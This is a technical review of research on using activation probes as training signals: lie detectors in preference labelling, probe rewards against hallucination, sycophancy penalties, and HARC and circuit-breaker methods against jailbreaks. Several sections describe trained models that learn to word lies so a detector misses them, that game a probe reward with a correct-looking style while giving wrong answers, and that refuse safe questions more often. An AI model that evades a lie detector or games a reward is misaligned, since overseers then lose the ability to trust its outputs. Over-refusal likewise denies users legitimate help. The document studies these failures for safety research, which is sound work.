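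A KL penalty can only preserve the honesty that the reference model already has. If the reference model lied often, the penalty would help keep the trained model lying.

### One direction, two outcomes

Cundy and Gleave changed the probe's sensitivity by moving its threshold, without having to change the direction it read. At a threshold that flagged about 1 in 1,000 truthful answers, the probe caught 68% of lies, and GRPO with the default penalty produced a model that mostly lied. At a threshold that flagged 1 in 100, it caught 91%, and the model was mostly honest. In a training set of 58,500 pairs, the second threshold would send about 585 truthful answers for unnecessary review instead of 59, which is little extra work for a more honest model.

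The AUROC before training was the same in both cases, so a high AUROC at that stage is weak evidence that a direction makes a safe target.

After training, the detector's ranking of answers still separated lies from truthful answers better than its threshold did. The model trained with the 57% detector kept almost all its lies below the threshold used in its training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A developer could have caught more of them by lowering the threshold afterwards, though this would also have flagged more truthful answers. Only the detector's verdict affected the labels, so the model learned to keep its lies below the threshold, and training did not reward it for lowering their scores any further. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for this kind of adaptation.

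The direction also mixed honesty with wording. In an informal check on one conversation, the probe assigned a lie a probability of deception above 0.999, even when the lie was in Russian or in verse. Changing a few words to make the lie true brought the probability almost to zero. But a hand-written lie that borrowed vocabulary from truthful answers scored only 0.07. In DolusChat, the truthful answer often admits bad news that the lie hides, so a probe could do well partly by detecting wording typical of admissions.

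Some of the evasive answers were half-truths. One that Cundy and Gleave sampled admitted the central fact but misdescribed the background, and the probe gave it a very low score. Moving from flat denials to partial admissions is some improvement, but a user could still come away with a false belief.

A model can learn to evade a probe without losing its representation of the truth. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a linear probe fitted before training could still detect the truth after the model had learned to bluff. Jayabahu found much the same in a model rewarded for lying to rivals. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the probe always read the activations of the original Llama model, with the new answers as input. The evasion they measured therefore came from changes in the text of the answers, not in how the trained model represented them.

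### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and GRPO models with at most 8 billion parameters, and found no clear trend with size. Larger models could help, because probes tend to work better on them, or hurt, because a larger reward model can learn the probe's blind spots from fewer examples. A larger dataset might also help the reward model learn those blind spots. With 58,500 pairs, a detector that catches 95% of lies misses about 2,900, while one that catches 57% misses about 25,000. With ten times as many pairs, the 95% detector would miss about 29,000, which might be enough for the reward model to learn what the missed lies have in common.

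*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up that shares both authors, tested Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. It used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model ended up about equally far from its reference model. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was reliable when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, but doubtful below that.

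Much of this improvement may come from the starting models. Before training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often by making up details, and the largest did so less than 20% of the time. In the follow-up's statistical analysis, the reference model's rate of undetected lying predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for such lies did. With less sensitive detectors, that preference was stronger in larger models, as Cundy and Gleave had feared, but the reference models' greater honesty outweighed it.

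The follow-up also suggests that the original study undercounted lies. Both used GPT-4o to judge the answers, but the follow-up's instructions covered omissions and misleading hints as well as direct contradictions. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a 70% detector, GPT-4o classed 57.5% of answers as deceptive under the original instructions and 74% under the new ones. The verdicts differed on 33 answers, and a human who labelled these without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter one on 28. A low rate of lying under the original instructions, such as the 8% in the best GRPO run, could therefore miss some misleading omissions.

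Lying rose less steeply in the follow-up than in Cundy and Gleave's study as detectors became less sensitive. This may be because the follow-up handled the KL penalty differently and trained the reward model for less time. The abrupt change Cundy and Gleave saw may therefore depend on their settings. Both studies still found that the most sensitive detectors gave the most honest models.

### New data and unprompted lies

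The experiments so far trained the probe on the same kind of conversation it later checked. A developer often won't have labelled lies from the target task. The follow-up tried probes trained on two other datasets: MASK, in which a model is under pressure to lie, and a small set of simple factual statements from Marks and Tegmark. Models trained with these probes were about as honest as before, but the probes raised many more false alarms. The table gives the share of truthful answers that each probe flagged when its threshold was set to catch 90% of lies.

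| Probe's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple facts | 14% | |

Reviewing half of all truthful answers would remove most of the savings. An alternative is to skip the review and give every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether or not it is true. In Cundy and Gleave's early tests, this worked about as well as the full method, although lying seemed to rise again with the most sensitive detectors. That rise did not appear in the follow-up, even in a case where the probe wrongly flagged about half of the truthful answers. But neither study measured how helpful the answers were, so nobody knows what else the wrong labels taught the models.

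The models seem to have learned stylistic habits. After training, the smallest Qwen model began nearly every answer with the same apologetic phrase. It had learned wording that the reward model scored highly regardless of the answer's content. The phrase was not mainly a means of lying, since many of these answers were truthful.

Both studies simplified the developer's problem in other ways. The models had already learned to be fairly honest as assistants, which made the KL penalty more useful than it would be for a model without that training. The simulated labellers followed a fixed rule, and every pair contained a truthful answer and a lie, whereas real labellers mostly compare two honest answers of different quality. Every lie also contradicted something in the conversation, so another model could have caught it by reading the text. Lies that depend on a hidden belief would better test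 whether reading activations helps, but existing probes do much worse on models trained to tell such lies.

The follow-up's probes also missed most of the lies that models told without being instructed to deceive. At the threshold used in labelling, the probe flagged only 9% of these lies for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Many of the lies were subtle, and a few disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so some may barely count as lies. But if these rates held for the lies that a developer wanted to train away, $q$ would be far below 1/3. Even if the model learned nothing about the probe, an unprompted lie would then receive an average reward of between 1.7 and 1.9, compared with 1 for the truth.

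## Rewarding a model with probes for made-up facts

Cundy and Gleave's probe only helped to choose labels, which a second network turned into rewards. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probe scores as the reward itself, to reduce hallucinations (made-up details) in Google's Gemma-3-12B. Their finished system's answers contained 58% fewer false claims than the original model's. Most of this reduction came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, and only 10 of the 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims unaided.

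### From a false claim to a reward

The roughly 20,000 training prompts call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as law, medicine and biography. A typical answer contains 64 checkable claims. Each answer goes through four steps in training.

1. A probe locates the claims, such as names, dates and citations.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags the claim if the estimate is at least 0.7.
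3. The model sees the flagged claim in a new context and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it. It makes 32 attempts, each a short continuation of the answer.
4. A probe for corrections or a probe for retractions scores each attempt, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely.

During training, all four probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text that the model being trained has written.

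Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model with web search, provided the labels for the probes. It checked about 5 million claims from the original model's answers and judged 23% of them false. Gemma then tried to correct or retract the false claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. 15% of Gemma's corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of its retractions.

The reward for a correction is the probe's estimate of the probability that it succeeded, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier, so their reward is only 65% as large for the same score. The original Gemma also checks that each attempt is readable and specific. The reward is −0.2 for an unreadable attempt and zero for a vague one or for keeping the claim.

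Even with the discount, the model first learned to retract. After 60 training steps, it successfully retracted 50% of the false claims that the monitoring probes caught and corrected fewer than 3%. An adjustable penalty, which grows while retractions make up more than 40% of attempts, then led it to correct more claims. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%. The combined success rate was no higher than at step 60, so the later training mainly replaced retractions with corrections.

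### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new prompts, again with Gemini as the judge. The table shows the average number of false claims per answer, calculated from their detailed results.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Points of reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
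| After counting what the repairs fixed and damaged | 7.4 | 13 |

The 10 points are a side effect, because training rewarded only the repairs, not the first draft. They also came late. At step 60, the model was already retracting many false claims, but its first drafts still contained as many false claims as before.

The 35 points come from the effect of a repair on the rest of the answer. Once a repair states that a court case did not happen as described, the model no longer builds further claims on the mistake, and it may become more careful in general. Much of this effect requires no training, since inserting the original model's own clumsy repairs cut its false claims by about a quarter.

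With the same monitoring and insertion, the original model reduced made-up facts by 31% in total. The trained model reduced them by about 57% with one attempt at each repair, and by 58% when the probes chose among 32 attempts. Training added about 25 percentage points to the reduction. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used to train the reward probes achieved a 39% reduction in a single run, but did not improve first drafts.

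The last 13 points are a net figure. On average, the repairs corrected or retracted 3.1 false claims per answer but wrongly challenged 0.9 true ones. Nearly two thirds of the successful repairs were retractions, which warn the reader about a claim without supplying the right answer.

### False alarms and missed claims

On the trained model's answers with repairs inserted, the monitoring probes had a precision of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Their recall, or true positive rate, was 0.56, so they missed more than four of the 9.6 false claims in an average answer.

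Training also made the model almost never keep a true claim that the probes had flagged by mistake, whereas the original model kept such claims about 38% of the time. This happened because keeping a claim earned no reward, while any readable and specific challenge earned some. The reward probes could not discourage such challenges because Prasad and colleagues had trained them only on repairs of false claims.

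This does little harm while the monitor is precise. The trained model successfully repairs about 58% of the false claims that the probes flag, and challenges nearly all the true ones. If $p$ is the precision, successful repairs outnumber wrongly challenged truths only when

$$0.58\,p > 1 - p$$

which requires a precision above about 0.63. On an unfamiliar subject, a less precise monitor could make the answers worse.

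In one of the random examples that Prasad and colleagues published, the model invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real Supreme Court case on taxing dividends. It then made a bad repair, withdrawing the details by suggesting that the case did not exist. In about 3% of answers, an early mistake of this sort disrupted the rest, and the model repeatedly discussed a case and then denied knowing about it.

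### Checks for side effects

The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not reduce its false claims simply by making fewer claims. Inserting repairs lowered the total to 59.1, but false claims fell by more, so the number of claims that Gemini did not judge false rose from about 46 to 49.5. Gemini also compared 999 pairs of answers, without inserted repairs, for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. It chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so the model is unlikely to have simply become vague.

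Scores on ten standard tests changed little. The largest change was on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The loss is small but unwelcome in a method meant to improve factual accuracy.

Rewarding a model with probes saves money, though the cost of labels for the probes offsets part of the saving. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with search would have cost at least $344,000. Their comparison leaves out the labels, which required roughly 1.7 million search requests and would cost about $60,000 at the same price per request. A developer pays for the labels only once, so the saving grows with the amount of training.

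### What the reward measured

The probes in this experiment are not single directions, because they combine readings from many tokens. Stripped down to one attention head, the score is

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{k \cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{k \cdot h_j}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the rescaled activation at token $t$. The vector $k$ determines each token's weight, and $v$ determines its reading. If two tokens have readings of 3 and −2 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 2.5, while a plain average would be 0.5.

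The correction probe has 32 such heads, each with its own $k$ and $v$. The retraction probe has eight and reads two layers. The probe that locates claims is a small transformer with four layers. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can reward a model based on what a small network extracts from its activations, but it doesn't show that a single truth direction would have worked.

The probe labels are Gemini's verdicts after a web search, and Gemma's beliefs may differ from them. Prasad and colleagues nonetheless describe the probe scores as readings of the model's beliefs. Training a probe on these labels finds whatever in Gemma's activations best predicts Gemini's verdict, so the reward is a low-compute estimate of that verdict. The probe may be detecting that Gemma represents the claim as false, but it may also be detecting low confidence, or that the claim is a citation, if Gemma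 often invents citations.

Any bias in Gemini's grading can affect the reward. In another of the random examples, the model replaced an invented 2010 study with a general statement that numerous studies had explored the subject, and Gemini graded this as fixed. The new sentence is true but less specific. Prasad and colleagues partly guarded against such repairs by capping the reward for corrections less specific than the original claim. Gemini also graded the final results, so the headline figure would not show whether the model had learned to exploit Gemini's leniency. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand but do not give an error rate.

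Prasad and colleagues also tested whether Gemma could judge its own repairs without a probe. The original model attempted each repair 256 times. The probes selected a successful attempt 34% of the time, compared with 22% when Gemma rated the attempts from 1 to 10. An earlier version of the training that used Gemma's own ratings as the reward made the model hallucinate more. The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations contain information that it can't put into words. In their company's account, they suggest that a model may not detect that the user wants facts rather than fiction, or may check a fact in a part of the network that has little influence on what it writes. But the comparison was uneven, because the correction probe was trained on about 489,000 graded examples while Gemma's ratings relied on a prompt. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from Gemini's grades.

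### Why a frozen copy may help

When the probes run on a frozen copy of the model, the reward depends only on the text. Drift in the trained model's activations can't raise the score unless it changes what the model writes.

Even when the probes read an unchanged copy of the original model, the model being trained can write something that misleads them. Cundy and Gleave's detector read such a copy, and some of their models learned to word lies so that it missed them. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this, since Gemini's grades improved along with the reward. They acknowledge that stronger optimisation might change the result, but have not tested it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains the usual worry, which is that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

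After training, the reward probes selected repairs equally well from the trained model's activations and from the frozen copy's. Goodfire takes this as a sign that changing behaviour is "far easier than changing representations", but the experiment didn't compare the two, because a change in the trained model's representations could not raise its reward. The model may also have changed too little to test the probes. Tsatsos left four models trained with reinforcement learning out of a study of probe transfer because their activations were almost identical to those of the base models, so a probe would be expected to keep working. Gemma's word predictions had changed only slightly, with an average KL divergence below 0.02 per token on the claims.

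### Milder uses of a probe score

Researchers had put probe scores into a reward before, but with much less opportunity for a model to exploit them. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a linear probe to the activations of UltraRM, an open reward model with 13 billion parameters. They then subtracted the probe's sycophancy score $S$ from the usual reward $R$:

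$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

A chat model wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and the comment with the highest $\hat{R}$ was kept. Sycophancy was measured as how much more positive the comments were when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. Choosing from more comments increased this gap under the original reward and reduced it under the new one. The chat model's weights never changed, so it could not learn anything about the probe.

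Their probe still needed carefully chosen training data. When they trained it only on questions of opinion, it classed any agreement with the user as sycophantic, so it would penalise a model for agreeing that the Earth is round. They fixed this by adding examples in which the user described a film review correctly or incorrectly. A similar problem may remain in the poem examples, where the sycophantic comments took a side and the others were neutral, so a probe that penalised strong opinions would also have narrowed the gap.

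*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, applied similar corrections during DPO training. Penalising a linear probe's score for one formatting habit, such as bold text, could also reduce others, such as emojis and tables, so the probe seems to have detected style in general. Corrections for refusal fairly reliably made models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse harmful requests more often. General sycophancy barely changed. Even a strong penalty only returned it to its level before DPO, and a stronger one lowered scores on other tests.

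Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few clear examples of sycophancy. They also point out that a developer wants a model to stop accepting false premises but stay polite and agree when the user is right, and one score may not separate these behaviors. DPO learns from answers already in the dataset, so this experiment gave the models little chance to find text that fooled a probe.

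### A probe reward that failed

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, gave a model that chance. The paper is a student project for a Stanford course, with two reward runs on one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. It deserves attention because a short program can check the model's answers exactly. The task is the Countdown game, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 97 − 46 + 11 = 62.

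They first trained the model using the checking program's score as the reward. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning could then predict whether its answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. They then did two runs with the probe's score as the only reward, one starting from the trained model and the other from an earlier version. The table shows the average scores from the probe and the checking program.

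| Step | Trained start: probe | Trained start: program | Earlier start: probe | Earlier start: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the run that started from the trained model, the probe ended up rating the answers as nearly certain to be right, while the program's score fell by 25 points. Nothing looked wrong for the first 20 steps, so a developer who stopped there would have thought the reward was safe.

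The probe had partly learned to recognize a writing style that was more common in correct answers in its training data, with phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". In the run from the earlier version, 100% of answers had at least three features of this style, compared with 15% under ordinary training. The correlation between these features and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. When asked to make 25, the model used this style but answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

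Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue that training turned the probe's direction into one that the model uses. Before training with the probe reward, steering along this direction affected accuracy no more than steering along a random one. After training, at one steering strength, accuracy was 25% with the probe's direction, 17% with a random direction and 24% with no steering. Most of the difference between the two directions therefore came from the random direction lowering accuracy. This is weak evidence, because there were only 97 test cases.

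### Why the outcomes differed

Yeung and Ramaswamy blame the failure on letting training optimise the probe's score directly. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire did that too, so it can't be the whole explanation. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe read a copy of the model that they replaced with the latest version each round, so the activations could drift. Their KL penalty had a twentieth of the weight that Goodfire used, and their learning rate was ten times higher. Goodfire's probes were also more flexible, and were trained on far more labelled examples, which could help them tell a good answer from a good style. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The grading also differed, since the exact checker in Countdown would expose a failure that Gemini might miss.

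Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1 however well it scored on the probe. The model's first answer was correct 61% of the time, compared with 58% when the checker alone set the reward, a difference too small to be reliable. They also propose using a probe only to predict how well the model will do, so that training can compare the actual reward with the prediction. They did not test this, but *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a working version in which a linear probe estimates the expected reward and a separate verifier supplies the actual reward.

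Other recent designs also keep an outside check. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) combines a penalty from a frozen internal critic with a comparison against a reference answer. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) adds a score for attention patterns to the ordinary task reward. Leaving out such a check is risky with other kinds of reward too. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) tested rewards from models that score each step of a mathematical argument, and two of the trained models exploited the scores so quickly that they could not be given a final evaluation. The paper's remedy is to verify the final answers for 10% of the training data.

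Prasad and colleagues wanted probes because there is no cheap way to verify factual claims. They suggest calling on a more expensive judge when a probe is unsure, but this would miss text that fools a probe completely, because the probe would then be confident. Random checks would be more likely to catch such text. At Prasad and colleagues' prices, having Gemini check 1% of the repairs over 300 steps would cost about $3,400, slightly less than computing the probe rewards. These checks could show when the probes and Gemini begin to disagree, but not when both make the same mistake.

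## Training the harmfulness and refusal directions directly

Cundy and Gleave used a probe to label text, and Prasad and colleagues used probes to score it. A developer can also compute the loss directly from the activations, so that each training step changes the weights to move the activations towards a target. HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), a method from researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, does this with the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues separated. It cut a measure of successful attacks on two models by a factor of about 4.7. Ordinary training on refusal text, with a penalty for drift, seems to account for half or more of that improvement.

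### Earlier losses on activations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, trained small matrices, called adapters, that they added to a model whose original weights stayed fixed. For each instruction, the original model read three versions: the plain one ($h$), one that asked for a truthful answer ($h^+$) and one that asked for an untruthful answer ($h^-$). The target for the plain version was

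$$h_{\text{target}} = h + \alpha\,(h^+ - h^-)$$

The loss was the distance between this target and the adapted model's activation, measured over the reply. If the three activations are (2, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 1), then $\alpha = 1$ gives a target of (4, 1), which is beyond where the truthful prompt alone would move the model.

This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TruthfulQA from 31.0% to 42.3%, though the training instructions were unrelated to the test. The model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, so the result doesn't show that its own writing became more truthful. When Zou and colleagues studied how good or bad an outcome is, the direction found by logistic regression classified best but barely changed what the model wrote. Marks and Tegmark saw a milder form of the same pattern when they steered truth judgements.

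The circuit breakers that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced have no such target. They push the activations on harmful replies away from their original values $h_0$, and hold the activations on ordinary conversations in place:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h, h_0)\big), \qquad L_{\text{ordinary}} = \lVert h - h_0 \rVert$$

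Across ten test conditions, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that the interrupted replies are often gibberish.

Circuit breakers need examples of harmful text but not a harmfulness direction. One variant worked when it pushed the activations towards a new random vector at each step, but pushing them towards a single fixed random vector failed. The choice of examples mattered more. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime protected the model less against other harms than training on a broad category.

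Zou and colleagues also used the same data to train a linear probe that stopped a reply as soon as any token looked harmful. Across five conditions, the probe reduced the Mistral model's average compliance from 80.6% to 19.0%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 11.2%. The probe therefore provided most of the benefit without changing the model, at least against attackers who weren't trying to fool the probe.

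### Four directions and a hinge loss

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, start with the two directions in the prompt, harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template. They found that some jailbreaks hide the harm signal in the prompt, but that it returns while the model is writing its reply. They therefore added two directions for the reply, using activations averaged over its first 32 tokens:

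$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{reply}} \propto \bar{h} - \bar{b}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{reply}} \propto \bar{r} - \bar{h}$$

Here $\bar{b}$, $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{r}$ are the averages for ordinary replies, harmful replies and refusals. The models normally refused harmful requests, so the researchers obtained harmful replies by erasing the refusal direction.

The harm direction in the reply probably tracks whether the conversation began with a harmful request, rather than how harmful the reply is. Its cosine with the refusal direction is positive, at 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 in Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 27. That means $(\bar{r} - \bar{h}) \cdot (\bar{h} - \bar{b}) > 0$, so refusals score higher on the harm direction, on average, than harmful replies do. If the direction measured how harmful the reply is, harmful replies should score higher than refusals.

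Training measures each reading as the cosine between an activation and a direction. For a harmful request, the prompt loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.5. If the harm reading is 0.4 and the refusal reading is −0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. This is called a hinge loss because each term stays at zero once its reading reaches the margin. For a harmless request, the loss is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$, so the same two readings would cost 0.4. The reply has a loss of the same form.

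This formula doesn't couple the two readings, despite HARC's name. Raising the refusal reading from −0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.6 whether the harm reading is 0.4 or −0.4, because which formula applies depends only on the dataset's label. A loss such as $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}} - p_{\text{ref}})$ would tie refusal to the model's harm reading. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling arises only indirectly, over many steps.

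The full loss has two more terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{reply}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{text}}$$

The KL penalty, measured against the original model, applies only to harmless conversations. The last term is ordinary training on refusals, such as "I'm sorry...", to harmful requests. Training runs for 4,000 steps and changes only an adapter with about 1% as many parameters as the model.

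### Choosing layers and recomputing directions

HARC applies its activation losses where harm and refusal are most distinct, and where each concept looks similar in the prompt and the reply. Every layer gets a score:

$$\text{score} = (1 - |c_{\text{prompt}}|)\,(1 - |c_{\text{reply}}|)\,|c_{\text{harm}}|\,|c_{\text{ref}}|$$

The first two cosines compare harm with refusal, one in the prompt and one in the reply. The other two compare each concept's prompt version with its reply version. With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the score is (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.3) × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19. Training starts with the two best layers and expands to four over the first 1,000 steps. The final layers were 25–28 in Llama and 21–24 in Qwen.

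As the adapter changes the activations, the original directions stop matching the differences they were meant to capture. Every 200 steps, HARC computes fresh directions from the current model and blends them with the old ones:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \text{normalize}(0.7\,v_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{fresh}})$$

### Attacks, over-refusal and larger models

Chua and colleagues tested four published attack methods with 100 requests each. They measured over-refusal on the safe questions in XSTest and retrained several rival methods for comparison, including RepBend, which also uses a loss on activations.

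| Method | Attack score, Llama 8B | XSTest refused | Attack score, Qwen 7B | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text only | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

Models trained with RepBend resisted attacks by refusing nearly everything, whereas HARC made both Llama and Qwen refuse fewer safe questions than before. HARC also barely changed their average scores on five capability tests (0.670 against 0.668 for Llama and 0.717 against 0.714 for Qwen).

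GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the attack score is the average rating minus 1, divided by 4, so it is not the share of attacks that succeed. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were fully harmful, or that every reply gave only a warning or some general information.

The 4.7-fold comparison may also be unreliable, because HARC may have been scored differently from the original models. With 100 requests, this score can change only in steps of 0.0025, and the original models' results include values such as 0.6375 (printed as 0.637). But at this size, every individual attack score for HARC, and for the partial versions below that include the KL penalty, is a multiple of 0.01. The researchers may have rounded these scores, or they may have counted successful attacks instead of using this score.

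The larger models' scores don't have this pattern and still show a large effect. HARC lowered the attack score from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen-2.5-72B. But both models became more likely to refuse safe requests. On CoCoNot, another over-refusal test, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen. The paper describes the new rates as close to the original ones, which is hard to accept for Qwen.

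### How much the refusal text contributes

Chua and colleagues also trained partial versions of HARC. The scores below average three of the four attack methods.

| Terms in the loss | Attack score, Llama | XSTest refused | Attack score, Qwen | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text + KL | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
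| Both, + prompt directions | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| Both, + reply directions | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Refusal text and the KL penalty account for about 70% of HARC's total reduction in attack score in Llama and 50% in Qwen, without any loss on activations. The KL penalty also prevents most of the over-refusal that refusal text causes alone. Adding the activation losses roughly halves the remaining attack score in both models, a useful gain but much smaller than 4.7-fold.

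Prompt directions alone were more robust than the full method on Qwen, and either pair was about as robust as the full method on Llama, so the table doesn't show that robustness requires all four directions. The full method's advantage is in over-refusal, where it beats prompt directions alone by about one question on Llama and seven or eight on Qwen.

Every version was also trained on refusal text, and nobody has tested whether raising the two readings alone would make a model refuse. Because the loss applies to the activations of the model being trained, the model could learn to produce high readings that have little effect on its output, and the refusal text guards against this.

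### Whether HARC needs a concept of harm

The directions come from 300 harmful requests in AdvBench and 300 harmless ones in UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. Each class comes from a single dataset, so the directions could capture the style of a dataset as well as harm. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* reports that harm probes reached an AUROC of about 0.9 even near the start of pretraining, probably because a few words were enough to tell the classes apart.

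Some of HARC's results are hard to explain by vocabulary alone. A model that had learned to react to alarming words should have refused more of the safe XSTest questions, but both smaller models refused fewer. HARC also protected them against three attack methods whose prompts were not in its training data. But refusal text and the KL penalty also produced some of these effects, so the results don't establish that the directions themselves track harm.

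The fourth method, CodeAttack, is the clearest exception. HARC reduced its score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen, and the activations for these prompts stayed close to those for harmless ones. Chua and colleagues conclude that HARC can only amplify recognition that the model already has. They add that prompts nearly perpendicular to both directions provide almost no gradient. For a cosine reading, however, the gradient is

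$$\frac{\partial \cos\theta}{\partial h} = \frac{v - \cos\theta\,\hat{h}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is $h$ scaled to length 1. Its length is $\sin\theta / \lVert h \rVert$, which for a given $\lVert h \rVert$ is greatest when the two are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no CodeAttack prompts, so any protection had to carry over from other requests.

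A run with random directions in place of the four computed ones would be a better test. The training labels already identify which requests to treat as harmful, so giving those requests any distinctive activation might help the model learn when to refuse. This is plausible because random targets worked in one version of circuit breakers. Microsoft's *HARC* model card links to the code and the trained adapters, so other researchers could run the comparison.

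Another method improved robustness by making models rely less on the refusal direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, trained models to refuse while the direction was often missing from their activations. Erasing the direction led Llama 3 8B to comply with 53.3% of harmful requests before this training and 10.4% after it. With ordinary refusal training, the figure was 50.8%. If models can become safer by relying less on a direction, HARC's success is weak evidence that a high reading on that direction makes a model safe.

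### A target that moves during training

HARC recomputes its directions 20 times in 4,000 steps. If we ignore the rescaling to length 1, the original direction's weight in the blend is about 3% ($0.7^{10}$) halfway through and less than 0.1% ($0.7^{20}$) at the end. The fresh directions may resemble the original, but the loss doesn't require them to. Only the labels on the same 600 requests and their replies constrain the target. If training strengthens some accidental difference between the two sets, the next update will include that difference in the direction, and the loss will reward it.

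*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction in a small OLMo-2 model to training on the first tokens of refusals. HARC trains a model on stock refusals while recomputing the refusal direction, so the updated target direction may partly represent the opening words of those refusals.

Other researchers disagree about whether to update a direction during training. Yu and colleagues recomputed the direction every four steps because the activations kept changing. Xie and colleagues tried updating the direction in a similar method but found this "very unstable", so they fixed it in advance. They still reported about 95% fewer successful attacks. Both methods erase the direction during training, which may tolerate errors in the direction better than using it as a target.

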